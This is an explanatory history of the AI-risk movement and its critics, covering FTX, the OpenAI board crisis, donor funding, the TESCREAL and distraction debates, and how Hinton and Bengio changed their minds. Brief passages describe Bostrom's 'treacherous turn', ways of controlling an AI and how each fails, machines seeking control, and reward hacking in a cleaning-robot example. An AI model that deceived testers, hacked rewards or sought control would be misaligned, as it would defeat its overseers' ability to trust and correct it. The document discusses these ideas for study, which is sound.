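Bankman-Fried was a major success for effective altruism. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, took him to lunch in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and was soon worth billions. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with AI safety among its priorities, and MacAskill advised it.

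In November 2022, FTX customers tried to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. FTX had lent their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which had spent or lost them. FTX went bankrupt within days, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and researchers who had been promised grants did not get them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the movement's umbrella charity, agreed to return nearly $27 million to FTX's creditors.

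In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) argues that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried. Torres, a philosopher who once worked on existential risk and now calls the movement a dangerous cult, has a point about its ethics. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would take the bet and keep taking it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so ten bets raise it by about 22%, but anything is left only if he wins all ten, and the chance of that is about one in 840.

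Most effective altruists would refuse that bet, and MacAskill had written before the scandal that good ends don't justify fraud. Many people also steal from customers without an ethical theory to motivate them. The leaders' judgment of people is harder to excuse. Their movement claimed to be unusually good at estimating risk, but it either missed or accepted a very large risk in its own main donor. *Time* reported in March 2023 that colleagues had warned several of the leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier.

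FTX's collapse in November 2022 changed how outsiders saw people who worried about AI, though it was not evidence about AI itself. Outsiders who had associated the term "effective altruist" with earnest donors to malaria charities came to associate it with crypto fraud, and many AI-safety researchers stopped using the label. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the company's shares in Anthropic at a profit, for about $1.3 billion, and used the money to help repay customers.

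### The OpenAI board

On November 17, 2023, a year after FTX failed, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no details. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company, and its directors' legal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

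Two of the four directors who voted to fire Sam Altman from OpenAI had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The interim chief executive they appointed, Emmett Shear, was so active among rationalists online that Yudkowsky had named a character after him in his Harry Potter story. Without an explanation from the board, people who knew of these connections concluded that doomers had tried to wreck a company worth more than $80 billion. Two days after the firing, a Fortune headline described the investor Marc Andreessen as "furious" at the doomers. Vinod Khosla, who had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

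The evidence for this story is mixed. Ara quotes the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote that board members with ties to the rationalist movement did not trust Altman to build AI for humanity's benefit. But the other two directors had no such ties. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Hinton, who soon said he regretted his part in the firing. Toner later gave more ordinary reasons. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board found a breakdown of trust and did not think safety concerns were the cause.

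Some people thought the board had been right to fire Altman, and not all of them were effective altruists. Hinton, who was not part of the movement, said on winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024 that he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton*). He thought Altman cared much less about safety than about profits.

The affair did more practical damage to effective altruism than FTX had, because the movement lost a position of power when Toner and McCauley left the board. Investors and founders also began to treat a director's links to effective altruism as a business risk. The directors made this much worse by saying so little. If they had published their complaints about Altman's honesty on the first day, people could have judged those complaints instead of the directors' connections.

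### Did the donors buy influence?

The suspicion that public figures and donors shaped the reputation of AI-risk advocates has some basis. Over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and people trained with that money went on to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. More recently, donors have been paying for popular videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, calls the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

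In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) satirizes the funding of people who worry about AI risk. Greenwood imagines a society that, instead of asking aviation experts about drones hitting passenger jets, pays recent graduates and eccentric bloggers vast sums to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke about who gets the money is a good one, but the analogy is convincing only to readers who already think dangerous AI is about as likely as dogs with thumbs.

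The movement's defenders reply that nobody else would pay. This was largely true at first, and Transformer reports that US federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research. Even Russell, one of the field's best-known professors, started his research center at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. But this argument has become weaker over time. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on the safety of advanced AI, and AI companies now employ many safety researchers.

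The order of events also counts against the idea that donors bought the belief itself. Yudkowsky, Legg and Russell were worried before they had large grants, and Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute in 2012, years before he directed Moskovitz's money to it. The donations were also small compared with the industry's spending. Transformer puts the computing cost of training one leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so Coefficient's $205 million over nearly two years might not have paid for even one.

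Donors could pay more people who believed in AI risk to work on it. A young researcher who thinks AI could cause extinction can apply to several funders in a small circle, while one who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to apply and little chance of a grant. Ten years of such funding will produce many more AI-safety researchers whether or not their worry is justified, so their number is weak evidence for their case. Grantees may also hesitate to criticize a funder that provides most of their money. The publication Transformer is a partial counterexample, since it published a long article on how insular the field's funding and friendships are even though Coefficient, its main funder, is part of that field.

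Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company's safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, said that money on both sides has polarized the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

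Donors have been much more successful at reaching institutions than at persuading the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people still rank extinction last among possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

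## Why did researchers of AI's present harms object too?

Some of the harshest critics of AI-risk advocates already consider AI dangerous. They work in a field usually called AI ethics and study how existing systems harm people, for example through biased hiring software, facial recognition that sends police after the wrong person, and the traumatic work of filtering training data. Andrew Ng thought evil AI was as remote as overcrowding on Mars, and Yann LeCun trusted engineers to make AI safe, but the critics in AI ethics want much tighter control of AI companies now. They object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, and some also think the advocates' whole outlook is morally rotten.

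The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is the best known of these critics. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. She lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

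At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled first hearing the advocates' case more than ten years earlier. Someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of extinction by AI mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but the people who believed it were "fringe" and she could avoid them. Many researchers laughed at Elon Musk's talk of devils. By 2023, people who held this view were funding and running leading AI companies, and she felt they were keeping her from doing her job. Other researchers took the advocates more seriously as they gained influence, but Gebru spoke out because of that influence.

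### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they see as one bundle.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | The first organized form of transhumanism, from around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI is coming and will transform the world |
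| Cosmism (modern) | Humanity's successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better, as the rationalist community tries to do |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously |

Their paper appeared in *First Monday* in April 2024, in the same issue as Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography of AI safety. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes it, and the Truthdig event adds examples. The argument goes roughly like this:

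1. The seven ideologies share members and institutions. Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement, is a transhumanist and helped found longtermism. His institute shared offices with a leading effective altruist organization.
2. They descend from eugenics. Francis Galton's followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists such as the biologist Julian Huxley then developed transhumanism, the hope of going beyond humanity altogether. Genetic engineering later made it seem possible to do this within one generation.
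3. The old prejudices survive. Gebru and Torres cite offensive statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.
4. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI. People who promise utopia and people who fear extinction are "two sides of the same coin", because both groups believe that AGI will decide humanity's fate and that they should be the ones to manage it.
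5. The race does harm. Nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, and building one uses up resources and exploits workers. Companies that call this work "safety" can also avoid answering for the damage. Researchers should build systems with clear, limited purposes instead.

The evidence for the overlap is good, and several of these groups met on the extropians mailing list. Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist. The line of descent is less convincing for effective altruism, which also grew out of efforts to find the best charities for the world's poor.

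Even an accurate account of where the advocates' ideas came from would not show that their warnings about AI are false, because an idea can be sound whatever its originators believed. Galton also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and researchers now use them to measure racial bias in software.

Origins matter more when the question is what people want. If someone wants AGI because they hope to replace humanity with something superior, other people have good reason to ask about it. This is closer to Gebru and Torres's subject, which was why so many people treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. But people can fear AGI without wanting it. Gebru said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had not been part of the bundle. She thought Hinton had come to it through his former student Ilya Sutskever, and Bengio after talking to Max Tegmark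 of the Future of Life Institute. She may be right about who influenced them, but that doesn't show they were wrong to be persuaded.

Gebru and Torres's best argument is about testing and doesn't depend on eugenics. In the paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they contrast AGI with systems that have specific applications. Engineers can test a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but they have no comparable test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. The Singularity Institute had a similar worry, that an AI could look safe at first and still prove disastrous.

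### What the defenders said

Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label helps explain Silicon Valley to outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Torres (2023) says in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while.

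Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong complained of being portrayed as great friends with cosmists when he had never met one. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone trying to build AGI shares these worldviews, but people who use the acronym as an insult tend to omit that qualification.

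The more serious dispute is about future people. Torres describes longtermism as the view that the value of an action depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future. Torres cites an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in a billion billion would save 10<sup>40</sup> lives on average, far more than the 8 billion people now alive. Torres fears that people who reason this way could excuse almost any harm in the present, and quotes Bostrom calling history's worst disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

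Brennan defines longtermism more mildly, as the belief that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. He adds that philosophers in the movement mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. Torres did not invent the problem, since Gebru had heard such an argument from somebody who took it seriously. But most people who worry about AI think the danger is large and close, so they don't need to count future generations to find it alarming.

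Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. In her view, whether people worry more about AI or about something else, such as climate change, depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years. This is mostly right, but the two sides also differ in their values. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) observes that safety researchers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off, so the two groups could agree on how likely each harm is and still fund different work.

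### The distraction argument

In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The next month *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay criticizing how the public debate handles extinction risks, quotes the editorial's statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week after the editorial, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims about extinction sounded more like religion than research.

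Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had made the same complaint before the statement, saying that vivid stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. Gebru's examples of such issues include border systems used against refugees, false arrests based on facial recognition, and the Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT. One of those workers said that five months of the work had affected his mental state so badly that he lost his family.

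Company executives have also called warnings of AI doom a distraction, including Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere. Critics in AI ethics often say that such warnings benefit AI companies, but dismissing them can also be convenient for executives.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to state the argument precisely in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of extinction leaves less room for dealing with present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

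Swoboda and colleagues found little support for these claims. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of AI. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, dominated policy debates usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

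These examples show that politicians can still act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of these colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has a stake in the answer.

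### Testing it on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned each participant to read five news items about extinction, five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

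Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction stories changed ratings of *immediate* harms. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the stories had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

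| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3,000 people) | Capability, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 (3,000 people) | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 (4,800 people) | Capability, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

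If extinction stories distracted people, these ratings should have fallen, but six of the seven rose. Only one rise was clearly more than chance. The one fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

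This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. But the participants were paid volunteers from an online survey site who had just read a few headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk as worrying, while a foundation has to divide a fixed budget. In a University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

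*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which many of the critics had complained about most. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers saw the safety side recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in government and attracting more money, though some safety researchers dispute the imbalance. Nobody has yet tested this part of the argument as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on readers.

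### Two fields that rarely work together

If safety and ethics researchers regularly worked together, they would have less reason to see each other as rivals. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were about something else, leaving 6,442. Of these, about 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.

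Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the total because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers each field's own figure.

That arithmetic has no category for authors who work on both subjects, although Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the authors in this network as mixed. They seem to have left these authors out or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would make the fields look more separate than they are. But the 51% figure may overstate the overlap, because an author could count as mixed by using a single term from each list, and "transparency" is on one list while "AI transparency" is on the other.

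Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of researchers were linked by a chain of no more than five collaborations. Among pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were linked this way, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so the two fields were somewhat separate. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were linked, which means ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers. Their field is scattered, which may help explain why they felt outmatched by a better-organized movement.

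In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how AI safety and AI ethics papers treat each other's field. They found that 95.4% did not engage with the divide. Most of these papers probably had no reason to, since someone studying bias in mortgage lending has little need to discuss rogue AI. Of the other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged both fields without connecting them closely, 59 tried to bridge the gap critically, and 32 were openly confrontational. Ethics papers were more often confrontational. But openly confrontational papers made up fewer than 1% of the total, so the public quarrel makes the research look more hostile than it is.

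### Attempts at reconciliation

The quarrel had become personal by 2023. Gebru complained that when CNN asked Hinton about the concerns she had lost her job over, he treated them as minuscule compared with his own. Safety researchers resented being called religious fanatics or eugenicists when they thought they were trying to save lives.

Bristow and colleagues argue that much of the vocabulary makes the divide worse. "Near-term" misdescribes discrimination, which will still be a problem decades from now, and "long-term" misdescribes dangers that some researchers expect within ten years. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that someone wrongly arrested because of a computer error is safe. Both sides think AI companies neglect their responsibilities, want regulation, and fear that design flaws will be harder to fix later.

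Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two sets of worries by arguing that many smaller harms could cause an existential catastrophe without one decisive takeover, by gradually weakening a society until it can't survive a shock. If she is right, someone working on disinformation or surveillance is already working on existential risk. Her argument won't satisfy critics who object to ranking extinction first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI may do to people in poorer countries.

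Roytburg and Miller make more practical proposals. They want shared tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat different groups fairly, and conferences where reviewers from both fields judge joint work. They also suggest borrowing methods. For example, ethics researchers could use safety researchers' tools for examining what happens inside a model to find out whether a hiring system relies on an applicant's race.

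The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds a conference for both fields, though Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from the conference's 2026 attendees. They write that AI safety has broadened in response to its critics and now includes more work on governance and on how whole systems fail. But the technical researchers in their survey still collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, and tended to place less value on studies of how AI affects people.

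## How did the warnings win over established researchers?

By 2023, many leaders of AI research were saying in public much of what the Singularity Institute had said a decade earlier. Their own accounts and the order of events suggest that advances in AI did the most to change their minds. By then, respected supporters and less dramatic language had made the subject easier to discuss.

### Who counted as credible

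In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander, who sided with the advocates, recalled that when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk announced that they were worried, critics answered that none of these men were AI researchers and that the real experts weren't concerned.

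Alexander responded in May 2015 with a list of experts who were worried about AI risk, limited to respected scientists at big companies and full professors with many highly cited papers. Besides Russell, McAllester and Legg, he named Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for good results), and Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London. Davison had taken the Singularity seriously since 2006, but wrote that he risked "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" by saying so. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously. If he was right, some of the researchers who later seemed to change their minds were already worried before they said so.

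A list like this can show that worried experts exist, but not how common they are. Some people on it weren't worried in the usual sense. Hans Moravec, for instance, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Alexander's account of how the demands changed is a personal recollection. He quoted articles from 2014 and 2015 but nobody from 2007, and the people who later asked for experts may not have been the ones who had laughed at crackpots.

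One reader objected that people who are optimistic about superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, so their belief proves little. Alexander answered that people couldn't dismiss the experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because then they could never trust anyone. Another reader pointed out that both could be true. That is correct, but it leaves only the arguments to judge by, and the advocates had always wanted people to examine those.

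Alexander also thought the two sides hardly disagreed. Skeptics such as LeCun granted that somebody should think about the risk and draw up precautions, as long as nobody panicked or tried to ban AI research. Alexander said he and the movement's leaders agreed "whole-heartedly" that demanding a ban was idiotic. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) summed up the common ground as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". The advocates were easier to agree with in 2015 partly because they were asking for so little. Yudkowsky demanded a ban eight years later, in *Time*.

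### Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) made much the same argument as the Singularity Institute, but developed it at far greater length and popularized terms that researchers still use. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making more paper clips. A "treacherous turn" happens when an AI that cooperated while it was weak stops once it is too powerful for anyone to force it to. If that is possible, an AI's good behavior in tests is poor evidence that it will behave well later.

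Bostrom considered ways to control such a machine, such as cutting it off from the outside world, limiting it to answering questions, or teaching it human values, and explained how each might fail. He didn't commit to a date, and he warned readers that many of his points were probably wrong.

Karnofsky noticed at the time that AI researchers received the book more warmly than they had received the same ideas from the institute. Bostrom's position at Oxford and his caution probably both helped, but nobody can tell how much each contributed. The change began before the book came out, though. When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, months before publication, DeepMind's founders made an AI ethics board one of their conditions.

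### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, brought the two groups together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. It barred journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among the organizers Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the skeptical 2009 panel, Russell, DeepMind's three founders, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the conference.

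Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute had been on the 2009 panel, but in San Juan Yudkowsky discussed the intelligence explosion on a panel with Legg, Vinge and the roboticist Murray Shanahan, after talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Michael Vassar and Geoff Anders of Leverage Research also attended, so the organizers had not excluded the stranger parts of the advocates' circle. But most sessions were about law, the economy and how soon human-level AI might arrive, which probably made it easier for doubters to attend.

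In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had wanted careful study but felt no great urgency, because the warnings came from "outside AI" and seemed "too alarmist". He wrote that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

Selman credited a series of events, but mainly that "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". For decades researchers had written programs that could plan, reason and make decisions, assuming that some other system would tell the programs what was in front of them, but no system could do this well. Selman described even Stanley, Stanford's driverless car of 2005, as driving around "blind". Now that neural networks were learning to recognize objects and speech, engineers could connect them to the older techniques, and Selman expected the combination to make a major difference.

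The breakthrough also gave researchers less reason to be sure that the next large advance was far away, because the field had not predicted this one. Selman noted that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and had only needed far more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on neural networks.

Selman's account is credible because he had co-chaired the panel whose mood he described. But scientists may find it more comfortable to say that progress changed their minds than that outsiders had a point. Selman also did not claim that the field agreed on what to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 could make their experiments safer by physically containing them, but AI researchers could hardly contain face recognition, which already existed.

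Selman preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behavior or a second AI that watches the first. When he presented this idea to other professors, he labeled it "Friendly AI by design (Russell)", although "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term.

An open letter accompanied the conference, and its signers called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". The letter did not mention extinction. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports that more than 70 people had signed by January 11. The signers included Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, as well as the president of AAAI and Horvitz, who had once compared talk of superhuman machines to the Rapture.

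More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute. AAAI reprinted it in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a note that many AAAI Fellows had signed. Anyone who wanted AI to work properly could agree with the letter, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many feared a catastrophe. But critics could no longer easily say that only outsiders cared about the subject.

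### The robot and the vase

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley went further in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.), which barely mentioned superintelligence. They cited Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They wrote instead about accidents, meaning harm that designers cause by mistake, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

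| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it closes its eyes |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out somebody's phone because nobody has time to check everything it discards |
| Safe exploration | It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
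| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor |

Amodei and colleagues used the vase example to turn a philosophical worry into something a student could test. In a version with invented numbers, a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The direct route takes 4 seconds but breaks a vase, while the way around takes 6. The robot scores 6 points if it breaks the vase and 4 if it doesn't, so it breaks the vase. Amodei and colleagues discussed several remedies, which the same numbers can illustrate.

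1. **Penalize breaking the vase.** With a penalty of 3 points, the direct route scores only 3, and the robot goes around. But the designer would also have to think of every electrical socket, wall and laptop in the building.
2. **Penalize any change.** The robot now loses 3 points for each object, apart from the box, that ends up different from how it started. This covers the sockets and laptops, but suppose that a woman in the office reaches for her coffee. If she picks it up, the robot loses 3 points. If it spends a second blocking her, it loses only 1, so it blocks her.
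3. **Penalize only changes that the robot causes.** The designer compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The woman would have picked up her coffee anyway, so the robot has no reason to stop her.

The third version has a gap too, because doing nothing isn't always harmless. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

The robot breaks the vase for the same reason that Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner: nobody had put what the owner cared about into the machine's goal. But Amodei and colleagues also suggested an experiment. A researcher could simulate a room with a block to move and vases in random places, and see whether a program learned to avoid the vases without being told to.

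*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) soon provided tiny simulated worlds for such tests. Two standard learning programs became good at collecting the reward they could see, but they failed the tasks in which that reward left out something the designers wanted. By 2020 the subject looked like ordinary machine learning. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) cites *Superintelligence* alongside technical papers on reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls "Concrete Problems" a "landmark paper".

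A graduate student could now publish on part of the advocates' problem without defending Yudkowsky or even believing that AI might kill anyone, so the growth of this research doesn't show that the people doing it had accepted the warning. Building a robot that avoids breaking vases would also leave researchers a long way from being able to control a superintelligence.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

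Geoffrey Hinton left his part-time job at Google in May 2023 because he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said (Fortune, 2023). He had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (DW), but his new estimate was 5 to 20 years (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*).

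Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan, which covered a talk he gave that week. He now thought that digital machines had a large advantage, because one can pass on what it has learned to another almost immediately. People convey only about 39 bits per second by speaking. At that rate, it would take about 1,300 years to convey the 1.6 trillion bits in a neural network with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each. A fast data-center connection can copy them in less than a minute. Hinton also feared that machines would set themselves subgoals and seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. This is the third step of the advocates' argument.

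Bengio gave a fuller account of his own change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument, but did not change the direction of his work. He still thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably be so different from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Ng had made a similar argument.

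When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. For more than two years he had also been working on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they still lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

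Bengio's case suggests that progress in AI can persuade a researcher when argument alone doesn't. In 2019, one of the most respected people in his field gave him a clear version of the argument, and it barely changed his view. By the spring of 2023 the argument was the same, but AI was much better. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and he was also talking to people who were already worried. His acknowledgments thank David Krueger, who had worked on existential risk for years.

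Bengio thinks his feelings had held him back. He told Time it was like living what you believed was a good life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. In an essay, he admits that before 2023 he had been "somehow looking the other way".

LeCun saw the same progress and was not persuaded. According to jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, he kept calling people who warned of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers". jai argued that people could still object to the warnings, but not on the grounds that this was "a fringe idea that actual AI experts do not take seriously". That argument is a good answer to the charge that the advocates were fringe, but it does much less to show that they were right, since LeCun is also an expert and disagreed with them.

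### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger had suggested a single sentence so that people who disagreed about other things could sign it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and more than 100 AI professors. Horvitz and Selman, who had reported their panel's "overall skepticism" 14 years earlier, also signed.

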